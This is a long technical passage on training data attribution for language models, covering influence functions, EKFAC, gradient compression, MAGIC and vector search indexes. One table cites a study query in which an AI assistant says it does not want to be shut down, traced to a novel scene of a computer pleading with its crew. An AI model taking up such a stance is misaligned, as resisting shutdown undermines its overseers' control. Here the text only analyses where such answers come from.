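The document z now scores three times as high as z′. The rest of the training data strongly constrains the parameters along the first direction, so losing one document would barely move them. In a language model, this direction might represent something like ordinary punctuation, which the model learns from nearly every text. Few examples constrain the second direction, so removing a document that pushes the parameters along it would move them more.

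The lead depends on the damping. Without damping, the scores would be 4.67 and 0.89. With a damping of 50, they would be 0.141 and 0.136, nearly tied again, because a large λ outweighs the differences in curvature.

Which example scores higher also depends on the eigenvalues. If K-FAC's directions were right but its eigenvalues were swapped, at 0.5 and 9, z′ would score higher, 8 to 6.2.

### Top examples in models of different sizes

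Before 2023, the largest models anyone had analysed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied EKFAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

They tested their scores against the PBRF because retraining such models would have taken too much compute and, by Bae and colleagues' argument, would have been the wrong comparison anyway. On several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EKFAC correlated with the PBRF better than plain dot products did. EKFAC also did about as well as LiSSA, an iterative method that may need thousands of steps for every query, and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. These tests support EKFAC as an estimator of the PBRF, but they don't measure how well it predicts the effects of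 retraining. The largest model tested this way had 810 million parameters, whereas the most interesting results come from the 52-billion-parameter model.

The table shows a highly ranked training sequence for four of the queries.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down | News about a coalition that has "no right to continue existing" | Scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew |
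| An assistant refuses to trade a little harm for more helpfulness | Comment on parody that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" | Discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
| A sum about how many clips Natalia sold | Court document about the clips on a lift | Worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | Textbook passage on the Consumer Price Index | Economics questions that mention the Consumer Price Index |

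For the three longer queries, the small model's sequence shares little with the query beyond some words, while the large model's sequence shares the query's subject or kind of reasoning. The inflation query is different because it asks for a simple fact, and for simple facts the top sequences often contained the answer at every model size.

The same trend appeared across languages. The researchers took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries and scored those sequences against Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

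The researchers also found a limitation that did not fit this picture of growing abstraction. A training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the query is about who the first President of the United States was, a text has to mention the presidency before it mentions George Washington. When they reversed the order, the influence fell nearly to zero.

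Because EKFAC treats each layer separately, an influence score is a sum of contributions from the layers. On average, these contributions were spread about equally across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. The upper layers contributed more for memorised quotations and simple facts, and the middle layers produced the most abstract matches. Many earlier studies scored only the final layer to save time, which would have hidden these differences.

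Grosse and colleagues measured influence as the change in the log-probability of an answer. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query.

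Three choices limit how far we can trust the lists. The researchers searched only part of the pretraining data, and for some queries only a shortlist selected by keyword. They scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's parameters, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also excluded sequences whose score came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, although they didn't know whether these were errors or real influences.

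That last choice affects which examples appear in a table like the one above. But they applied the same filter to models of every size, so it probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend is also only in estimated influence, since nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the novel to test whether its response about being shut down would change.

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

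Using some curvature is clearly better than using none, but it isn't obvious that more accurate curvature is better still. The influence formula rests on assumptions that networks violate, so its estimates could be wrong even with an exact inverse of the curvature matrix.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough to use the exact Hessian. The networks were trained to classify 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits. For each setting, the team retrained about 5,000 models on random halves of the data to compute the LDS. The exact Hessian was the most accurate or nearly so, and accuracy fell at almost every step from there through Gauss-Newton, Gauss-Newton with separate layers, EKFAC and finally K-FAC.

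The next table shows how much of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC comes from each of the four approximations. A negative share means that the approximation slightly improved the LDS. The network had a depth of eight and a width of 16 units. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Approximation | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 100 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
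|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with Gauss-Newton | 0.04% | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore links between layers | 8% | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EKFAC's directions within each layer | 51% | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Drop the eigenvalue correction | 41% | 18% | 24% | 39% |

A large curvature error does not necessarily lower LDS much. After 1,000 epochs, EKFAC's choice of directions caused half the curvature error but less than a tenth of the loss in LDS. Ignoring the links between layers caused only a small curvature error but nearly half the loss in LDS. The eigenvalue correction helped throughout, although the methods also became more alike during training, so the shares in the last column are fractions of a smaller total.

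It is hard to know which column applies to a language model. Training stops before the model reaches a minimum, which suggests that the early columns apply and that using Gauss-Newton loses much accuracy. But language models are thousands of units wide, and Hong and colleagues note that very wide networks may fit Gauss-Newton's assumptions better. Their study did not include transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

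The results weaken one argument for EKFAC. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an upper bound on its error that depends only on the eigenvalues, and conclude that the error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their derivation assumes that EKFAC's directions are exactly right, but in Hong and colleagues' networks those directions matched the true ones less closely as depth increased.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use EKFAC as a starting point and then improve on it. Their method builds on the same kind of series as LiSSA. For a single number a between 0 and 1,

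1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

If a is 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, close to the exact answer of 2. If a is 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63, although the answer is 100. The matrix version likewise converges quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, and stopping early shrinks the contribution of the flat ones much as damping does. Wang and colleagues use EKFAC to rescale the directions first, so that none converges so slowly. With suitable settings, the first step of their method, ASTRA, gives exactly EKFAC's answer, and a few hundred more steps correct it.

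ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged the scores from several trained models. For a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, ASTRA's LDS with averaging was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC. These figures also temper Bae and colleagues' conclusion, because an accurate version of the damped formula still predicts a fair amount about retraining on random subsets, even though the formula may be approximating the PBRF.

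Wang and colleagues also found that flat directions were essential to good scores. This is awkward because the original formula is least reliable in those directions, and damping changes it most there.

A test on a very small language model fits their finding. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EKFAC with the Arnoldi method, which keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Arnoldi gave poor estimates and used about 120 times as much computation as EKFAC for each pair of examples. The same experiments suggest that Grosse and colleagues lost some accuracy by leaving out attention, but not a great deal. EKFAC's accuracy was 0.612 with the attention layers and 0.523 without them. However, the analysis covered fewer than 2 million parameters, and the model was far smaller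 than the 52-billion-parameter one.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Under the Influence* that in their experience the eigenvalue correction "does not clearly improve attribution". Because it also requires another pass over the fitting data, they left it out and used K-FAC. Their models were similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Their experiments test whether the top-ranked examples contain a particular grammatical construction or fact.

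This contradicts Hong and colleagues less directly than it seems to. An estimator can pick out sentences with the right construction even if it ranks their effects badly. Bad ranking would lower its LDS but might not affect its result on Sindlinger and colleagues' test. They also compressed the gradients before fitting K-FAC, so the eigenvalues have fewer directions to describe.

Damping could also explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues used none and discarded the directions with almost no curvature. Suppose K-FAC estimates an eigenvalue as 0.05 when the true value is 0.01. Without damping, that direction's contribution to a score is a fifth of what it should be. With a damping of 0.5, the divisor is 0.55 instead of 0.51, so the contribution is only about 7% too small. Correcting the eigenvalues may therefore help less in ordinary use than it did on the handwritten digits.

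A fair test would compare K-FAC and EKFAC against retraining, using the same language model and the same damping. In the meantime, a developer scoring a large corpus has little reason to skip EKFAC's correction, because she can fit it on a sample of the data and it will add little to the compute needed to calculate a gradient for every document.

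## Cheaper and more faithful estimators

EKFAC makes the curvature practical to approximate, but estimating influence still requires computing a gradient for every document. Each uncompressed gradient from a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, so the gradients for a billion documents would take up 14 exabytes. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces the total to about 131 TB, which fits in a single large storage server.

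Compressing gradients doesn't reduce the work of computing them. In the tests for *LoRIF*, one H200 chip took about 68 hours to compute gradients on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of at most 1,024 tokens each. At that speed, OLMo 3's training mix of about 6 trillion tokens would take the chip at least 180,000 hours, or 20 years. A thousand chips could finish in about a week, using roughly as much compute as one training pass over the corpus.

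Some newer methods reduce these costs. Others use even more computation than EKFAC in order to predict retraining better.

### Storing gradients or recomputing them

A developer can compute each document's gradient once, then compress and store it for later queries. Or she can stream the corpus, computing each document's gradient, scoring it against a batch of queries and then discarding it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that supports both methods. Streaming needs little storage and no compression, but the developer has to know her queries in advance, because any later query requires another pass over the corpus.

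*LoRIF* compares the two approaches on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. EKFAC streamed the gradients and took 20 hours to score the queries. LoGRA, which stored compressed gradients instead, took 37 minutes to prepare and 3.5 minutes to score the queries. However, the stored gradients took up 575 GiB, and LoGRA's scores were less accurate, with an LDS of 0.31 against EKFAC's 0.39.

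Streaming takes less computation per query as the batch of queries grows, because every query in the batch uses the same document gradients. Memory limits the size of the batch, since each query has its own 14 GB gradient. Grosse and colleagues stored only compressed query gradients to fit more of them in memory.

Reading a store also takes time. In the GPT-2 test, loading gradients took up 96% of LoGRA's query time. For OLMo 3, reading through a 1.76 TB store took 13 minutes. At that speed, a 131 TB store would take about 16 hours for each batch of queries, unless a search index let the computer skip most of it.

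### Compressing the gradients

The usual way to compress a gradient is random projection. Each number in the compressed version is the sum of the gradient's entries after each entry is given a random sign. Suppose the query gradient is (3, 1, 0, 2) and the document gradient is (1, 2, 1, 1), which have a dot product of 7. Applying the signs (+, −, +, +) to both gradients gives sums of 4 and 1, whose product is 4. The signs (+, +, −, +) give sums of 6 and 3, whose product is 18. The average of these two products is 11, which is a poor estimate, but the average over all possible sign patterns is exactly 7. Using more random patterns therefore gives a better estimate.

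For two gradients of length 1, the typical error is about one over the square root of the number of patterns. With 65,536 patterns, this is 1/256, or about 0.004. Much larger errors are rare, but some will occur among a billion documents. If none of the documents had any real similarity to the query, about 150 would still have an estimated similarity above 0.02. A document with a true similarity of 0.02 could be hard to distinguish from these false matches.

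TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) projects the whole gradient at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 65,536 patterns, the projection matrix would have about 460 trillion entries, so a computer has to generate it in pieces. RapidIn (Lin and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the gradient's entries, gives them random signs and sums them in groups. It then caches the short vectors for later queries.

LoGRA avoids the giant matrix by projecting inside each layer. Like EKFAC, it treats a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. It compresses each before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing each side to 32 numbers gives a gradient of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The two small projection matrices have about 260,000 entries, whereas a single matrix projecting the layer's full gradient to the same size would have 17 billion.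 The curvature matrix also shrinks to 1,024 × 1,024 entries, small enough to invert directly.

TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, adds two corrections. The first accounts for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which scales down the steps for parameters whose gradients tend to be large. TrackStar rescales the gradients the same way before comparing them.

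The other correction scales every gradient to the same length, so that a document with a very large gradient doesn't rank first for every query. Take a query gradient of (1, 1) and two documents with gradients (30, 10) and (2, 2). Their dot products with the query are 40 and 4, but after scaling, their similarities are 0.89 and 1, so the second document ranks first. Scaling may give a reader a more relevant list, but it discards information about the size of the effect. On GPT-2 small, with equal storage, TrackStar had an LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA.

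*LoRIF* further compresses the gradients produced by LoGRA's layer-by-layer projection. If the projection reduces each side of a layer to 256 numbers, the projected gradient is a 256 × 256 table with 65,536 entries. *LoRIF* can approximate this table as the product of one column and one row, which takes only 512 numbers. It also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature, because the full curvature matrix for such a layer would have 4.3 billion entries.

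The column and row are a crude approximation, retaining only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients on OLMo 3. But *LoRIF* finds that storage is often better used for a crude copy of a large projection than for an exact copy of a small one. On a tail-patch test of OLMo 3, LoGRA scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB of storage, while *LoRIF* used a larger projection and scored 0.99% with 647 GiB. On Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, LoGRA scored 0.18% and *LoRIF* scored 0.39%.

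These tail-patch results measure the effect of a single training step, not of full retraining. The two models' scores aren't comparable because the researchers tuned the learning rate by hand for each model and trained on the top 8 examples together for OLMo 3 but the top 48 for Apertus. The tests also covered only fine-tuning data, not the far larger pretraining corpora.

*LoRIF* includes one direct test of leave-one-out effects, on a GPT-2 task with 1,024 training examples. The test removed 50 of the examples one at a time and repeated each comparison with 50 seeds. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had 0.36. The task was tiny, but the result is useful evidence because few studies measure single-document effects.

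### What compression does to a ranking

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared random projection with the simpler method of keeping only some parts of the gradient. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. They had another model paraphrase each example, then tested whether the paraphrase's gradient was more similar to the original's gradient than to the gradients of four other examples with similar wording.

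The full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time. Random projections to 1% of the model's size reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly. A small selection of layer components, containing less than 5% of the parameters, did slightly better than either, at 99.8%. The selection method took about 4 hours in all, while the random projections took more than 900.

In a harder version of the test, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt. The full gradient then identified the original only 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while the best selection reached about 36%. Projection could not fix this because it reproduces the full gradient's already poor signal.

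These results favour selection, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the components by their accuracy on this same task. We also don't know whether the original example influenced the model's own answer most. The model may have learned to answer that way from other fine-tuning examples, in which case ranking the original lower would be correct.

Hinterleitner and colleagues' result is also in tension with *LoRIF*, where projection clearly lost accuracy. LoGRA's LDS was 0.31 when it kept about 1.6% as many numbers as GPT-2's layers have weights, but fell to 0.21 at 0.4% and 0.14 at 0.1%. One likely reason for the difference is that telling a paraphrase from four other texts is easy, whereas the LDS depends on many small effects. Curvature probably matters too. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared gradients without correcting for curvature, but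 LoGRA has to distinguish steep directions from flat ones, and a small projection blends them together.

### Using a smaller model

Developers can also save computation by getting the gradients from a smaller proxy model. Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) found that a change in training data generally affects the predictions of small and large language models in similar ways. A proxy may therefore help a developer compare broad kinds of data, but it may be less reliable for finding particular documents. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential sequences were very different for their small and large models.

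An off-the-shelf small model may have learned different things than the large model did, so *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) builds a proxy, called IProX, designed to preserve the large model's influence scores. Calculating influence took 38 to 44 minutes with IProX proxies, compared with about 90 minutes for the original 3-billion-parameter model. But IProX was tested on choosing fine-tuning data, where many different selections can work well, so the results don't show that it finds the same top ten documents as the full model.

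### Differentiating through training

All the methods so far analyze a finished model. A more faithful approach traces a document's effect through later training steps.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Training takes one step on the number 10 and then one on the number 2, and each step moves θ halfway to its number. After the first step θ is 5, and after the second it is 3.5. Without the step on 10, θ would have gone from 0 to 1, so that step raised the final value by 2.5. In the reverse order, θ would have ended at 5.5 with the step on 10 and at 1 without it, a difference of 4.5. An influence function computed on the finished model does not account for the order of the steps.

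To calculate such effects for every document at once, a computer works backwards from the end of training. It starts with v, the gradient of the measurement on the finished model. For ordinary gradient descent with step size η, it then repeats two operations for each training step:

effect of raising the weight of z = −η × ∇L(z) · v

new v = v − η × H v

The gradient ∇L(z) and the Hessian H are taken from the model at that point in training. The first line gives the score for each document in that step, and the second passes v back through the step. In the example, v starts at 1 and becomes 0.5 after passing back through the step on 2. The gradient for the number 10 was −10, so its effect is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5, as before.

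*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies this calculation to real training runs, including ones that use Adam. It gives the exact effect of reweighting without approximating curvature or requiring training to reach a minimum. The calculation needs the model's state at every step, which is far too much to store, so MAGIC saves occasional states and recomputes the ones in between. With Quirke and colleagues' scheme, a run of 10,000 steps needs disk space for on the order of 100 states.

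MAGIC also fixes the random seed, so it predicts how one particular training run would have gone if the data had been different and everything else, including the starting parameters and the data order, had stayed the same. This suits the developer of a misbehaving chatbot, who has one model to explain. If she wants to know about the training recipe in general, she can average the scores over several seeds, which takes several times as much compute.

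MAGIC's predictions are much more accurate than those of other methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, a Google language model, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC's LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EKFAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

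MAGIC still extrapolates linearly, so it becomes less accurate as the change to the data grows. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC's LDS for an image classifier fell from 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data to 0.78 when they removed 5%. Ilyas and Engstrom also note that training has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so developers have to modify them before training.

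Long training runs pose a bigger problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters as they learned new skills. Over full runs, the vector that MAGIC carries backwards grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to about 50 to 150 times over a thousand steps and more than 10¹⁷ times over ten thousand. Limiting the vector's size contains this growth but makes the scores inexact.

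The researchers therefore also tried short windows of training. On six of them, MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99, while gradient dot products scored between −0.08 and 0.21. But across all the windows tested on the smaller model, MAGIC's LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.996. Its near-perfect results on fine-tuning don't show that it would work equally well on all of pretraining.

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues published in 2024, is a cheaper compromise. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each, so it needs only a few saved checkpoints. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps of size η then has a simple total effect. Where an influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/σ, following the steps gives

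(1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ) ÷ σ

With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this factor is 0.1 for a curvature of 10 and 9.95 for a curvature of 0.001. A damping of 0.1 gives almost the same factors, 0.099 and 9.9. A training run of limited length therefore acts much like damping, except that the run determines the amount.

In Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for EKFAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, so most of the gain comes from following training in detail. SOURCE and MAGIC both need access to the training run, so an outsider with only a model's final parameters can use them to study her own fine-tuning, but not to explain how the original developer's training shaped the model.

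### One replay, many queries

MAGIC has to work backwards through training once for each query. Each pass, which Chen and colleagues call a replay, takes about as much compute as training the model.

However, one replay can handle any weighted combination of queries, so a developer who cares only about an average, such as the mean loss on 500 whimsical answers, needs just one. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had tried to keep it from learning dangerous biological knowledge. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text and traced its combined loss on a set of biosecurity questions back to individual tokens. To save computing resources, they trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of tokens and retrained the model, the loss rose by 0.062, compared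 with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

An average doesn't show which documents influenced each answer. Chen and colleagues try to recover this from a few replays, each on a different combination of the queries. Their method for predicting retraining, SPELL, chooses combinations that should reveal as much as possible about every query. It then estimates each query's scores from what that query has in common with the measured combinations.

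They tested SPELL on 500 queries to a 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories.

| Replays for 500 queries | LDS |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 500, one for each query | 0.995 |

A tenth of MAGIC's compute therefore gives only about two-fifths of its accuracy. This still beats using the 50 replays on 50 of the queries and estimating the rest from them, which gave an LDS of 0.27. The influences of different queries don't overlap enough for a few replays to capture them all.

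Chen and colleagues' second method, MAGE, aims instead to reproduce the influence scores. With 100 replays for the image classifier, its relative error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. The error measure gives most weight to queries with very large influences, so MAGE can have a small overall error and still predict poorly for most other queries.

### Sampling near the trained parameters

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. Their Bayesian influence function starts from the trained model and takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a gentle pull keeps the parameters near where they began. At each step, the computer records the loss on every document and every query. A document's score is the covariance of its loss with the query's loss:

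score of z = covariance of L(z) and L(q)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, changes that help the model predict the document also help with the query, and the score is positive, as it would be for an influence function. For small changes, the method gives about the same score as a damped influence function, but it can also capture nonlinear effects that a linear approximation misses.

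The method doesn't need to build or invert a matrix, so it suits large models with few documents. On 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EKFAC for the largest models tested. It can also compute the influence of every token on every other token in the same pass.

The Bayesian method has to run the model on every document for each of its roughly 2,000 samples. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so 2,000 samples would take as much compute as nearly 700 training passes over the corpus, compared with about one for EKFAC. The Bayesian method could therefore rescore a shortlist but not search a pretraining corpus.

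Its accuracy on language models is also in doubt. It matched EKFAC's LDS on small image classifiers but scored lower than EKFAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models. Better samplers might close it, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Recovering single effects from groups

If only one of eight documents matters, three group tests are enough to find it. Give each document a different combination of memberships in three groups, then measure which groups have an effect. *STRIDE* applies this idea to millions of documents. It measures the effects y of many random groups on a query, records which documents belong to which group in a table M, and looks for scores w that minimise

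½ × squared length of (y − Mw) + λ × sum of the absolute values of w

The first term makes the scores in each group add up to the group's measured effect, and the second pushes most scores to zero. If about 50 of 11.4 million documents matter, the theory requires on the order of 600 groups, and *STRIDE* used 1,000.

To avoid retraining a model each time, *STRIDE* learns a small correction for each group, which acts on the model's activations and shifts its predictions. Training favors corrections that improve predictions on the group's documents and leave other predictions unchanged. Because *STRIDE* retrains no model, the measured effects in y are themselves simulated.

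On a language model with 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18 billion tokens, *STRIDE* had an LDS of 0.17, against 0.11 for LoGRA, and took 9.9 hours rather than an estimated 52. GTE, which compares texts by their meaning without using the model, scored 0.13. *STRIDE* did better than the methods it was compared with, but all of them predicted the results of retraining poorly.

The assumption that 50 documents matter is also questionable. Influence was far more spread out in Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, where even the top 1% of sequences carried only part of the positive influence. In a corpus of 11.4 million documents, 1% is 114,000. If influence is that spread out, 1,000 groups cannot recover it, although they might still reveal a few unusually influential documents.

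### Which methods predict retraining best

The last three columns of this table give the LDS in three different tests. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | What the score estimates | Scale tested | Cost per query | GPT-2 trained from scratch | GPT-2 fine-tuned | 1.38-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Effect of one extra step | 7 billion parameters, 2.2 million examples | 0.4 seconds | 0.06 | – | – |
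| TrackStar | Damped reweighting effect, ignoring gradient size | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 0.5 seconds | 0.26 | 0.18 | – |
| LoGRA | Damped reweighting effect | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples | 0.4 seconds | 0.31 | – | 0.11 |
| LoRIF | Damped reweighting effect | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples | 0.6 seconds | 0.34 | – | – |
| EKFAC | Damped reweighting effect | 52 billion parameters, part of a pretraining corpus | 2.5 minutes | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |
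| SOURCE | Effect over a simplified training run | GPT-2, WikiText | Gradients at several checkpoints | – | 0.39 | – |
| MAGIC | Exact reweighting effect in one run | 7 billion parameters with an adapter, 130 million tokens | One replay of training | – | 0.98 | – |
| Bayesian influence function | Effect on the average loss near the trained parameters | Pythia language models, 400 sequences | About 2,000 runs over the documents, shared by all queries | – | – | – |
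| STRIDE | Share of simulated group effects | 1.38 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens | 70 seconds, including preparation | – | – | 0.17 |

The times in the first five rows come from the GPT-2 test in *LoRIF* and leave out preparation. They would be much longer for a larger model or corpus.

SOURCE clearly beat EKFAC in the one test that included both, although each scored 0.39 in separate tests. The highest possible score also differs between tests. *LoRIF* trained models from scratch on random halves of the data, so different seeds added noise, even after averaging five models per half. Tests of MAGIC usually remove a few percent of the data from an otherwise identical run, which leaves almost no noise. Some of the gap between 0.39 and 0.98 therefore comes from the difference in tests, but EKFAC scored only 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' direct comparison.

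Quirke and colleagues advise developers to use the method closest to MAGIC that their budget allows. This is sensible for someone who controls a fine-tuning run and has one important question about it. For hundreds of questions about a pretrained model, a store of compressed gradients is the practical choice, even though its rankings predict the results of retraining much less well.

A shortlist of candidate documents would not change this choice much. EKFAC's computation grows with the number of documents, so scoring a thousand candidates instead of a billion avoids nearly all of it. MAGIC scores every document in a single replay of training, but it has to replay the whole run even if the developer wants only one document's score.

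## Finding the top examples without scoring the whole corpus

To score only a thousand documents out of a billion, a developer has to know in advance which thousand to choose. The influence formula turns this into a standard search problem. Let u be the query gradient after EKFAC has multiplied it by the damped inverse curvature. Every document's score is then the inner product (another name for the dot product) of u with that document's gradient:

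I(z, q) = u · ∇L(z)

The document gradients don't depend on the query, so the developer can arrange them in advance for fast searching. Finding the vectors with the largest inner products is called maximum inner product search. *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (Shrivastava and Li, 2014) explains that recommender systems do the same thing, with one vector for a customer's tastes and one for each film.

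An index is a data structure that lets a computer find the best-matching vectors without reading them all. It could save most of the 16 hours it would take to read a 131 TB store of gradients, but the developer would still have to compute every gradient first. To avoid computing them all, the developer needs a method that takes less computation, either to shortlist examples or to replace the gradients.

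### From inner products to nearest neighbours

Most search software looks for nearest neighbours, the vectors at the smallest distance from the query. Distance and inner product are related by

|u − x|² = |u|² + |x|² − 2 u · x

If all the document vectors have the same length, the one nearest the query also has the largest inner product with it. If their lengths differ, the nearest vector can have a much smaller inner product than one farther away. For the query (1, 1), the document (2, 2) is at a distance of 1.4 and has an inner product of 4, while (30, 10) is at a distance of 30 and has an inner product of 40.

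Neyshabur and Srebro (2014), in *On Symmetric and Asymmetric LSHs for Inner Product Search*, fix this by adding one number to each vector. They first scale the query to length 1 and divide every document vector by the length of the longest, then append √(1 − |x|²) to each document and 0 to the query. Every vector now has length 1, and the order of the inner products stays the same because the query's 0 removes the added number from the inner product. In the example, the query becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the documents become (0.06, 0.06, 0.996) and (0.95, 0.32, 0). The second document is now nearer to the query, at a distance of 0.46 compared with 1.35 for the first.

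The conversion is exact, so any method that finds the true nearest neighbour also finds the highest-scoring document. But fast methods are only guaranteed to find approximate neighbours, and a guarantee about a neighbour's distance can become a much weaker guarantee about the document's score.

### What hashing guarantees

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which Indyk and Motwani introduced in 1998, sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors are likely to share a bucket. Neyshabur and Srebro's version draws a random plane through the origin and records which side each vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle θ fall on the same side with probability 1 − θ/π, which is 86% if their inner product is 0.9 and 50% if they are perpendicular.

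One plane doesn't narrow the search much, so a hash table combines several. With 20 planes, a document with an inner product of 0.9 lands in the query's bucket 4.5% of the time, and a perpendicular one about once in a million. If the developer builds 65 such tables, each with its own planes, she has a 95% chance of finding the document with the 0.9 inner product. In a corpus of a billion perpendicular documents, she would have to check about 62,000.

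The theorem behind this involves a target score S and a fraction c. If some document scores at least S, the search returns, with high probability, a document that scores at least cS. The search time for n documents grows roughly as n^ρ, where

ρ = log(1 − arccos(S)/π) ÷ log(1 − arccos(cS)/π)

The table applies this formula to a billion documents, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Scores use the scale from the previous conversion, where no document can score above 1.

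| Best score in the corpus | Score the search may settle for | ρ | n^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1,700 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.95 | 380 million |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 830 million |

Hashing is extremely fast if the best document scores well above the rest and the developer will accept a document with half the best score. It is hardly faster than scoring every document if she needs a score within 1% of the best, or if even the best score is low.

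The theorem also guarantees only one good document, not the top k, because the search stops early to limit how many documents it checks. A search that checks everything in the matching buckets would find each document above the target score with the same probability, so on average it would find at least 95% of them in the example above. This recall guarantee covers only documents above the target score, and there is no longer a limit on how many documents the search has to check.

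### What graph indexes guarantee

Many vector databases use a graph instead. Each vector is a node with links to some of the others, and a search starts at one node and keeps moving to the linked vector nearest the query. It usually keeps a few other close vectors as backups in case none of the links lead closer. Popular versions include HNSW and Microsoft's DiskANN. They often beat hashing in benchmarks, but their guarantees are weaker.

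DiskANN chooses the links for a vector v by going through the other vectors from nearest to farthest. After linking v to a vector a, it discards any vector b that is more than α times as far from v as from a, since a search can reach b through a. Typically, α is 2. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, prove that if DiskANN considers every other vector in this way, a search quickly finds a vector whose distance from the query is at most about (α + 1) ÷ (α − 1) times the smallest distance, or three times when α is 2.

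However, the proven limit on the time per step grows as (4α)^d, where d is the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really varies. With α at 2 and d at 10, (4α)^d is already over a billion, so the limit is useless for a corpus of a billion documents. Considering every vector also makes the index too slow to build. The practical version of DiskANN considers only a sample of candidates, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

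Indyk and Xu also constructed sets of points on which the practical version scanned at least a tenth of the collection before it reached any of the query's five nearest neighbours. The points lay in a plane, so the slow searches weren't caused by high dimension. HNSW and NSG, another graph index, performed similarly poorly. These sets were contrived, and Indyk and Xu stress that the indexes work very well in practice, but they advise users to check the answers on each new dataset.

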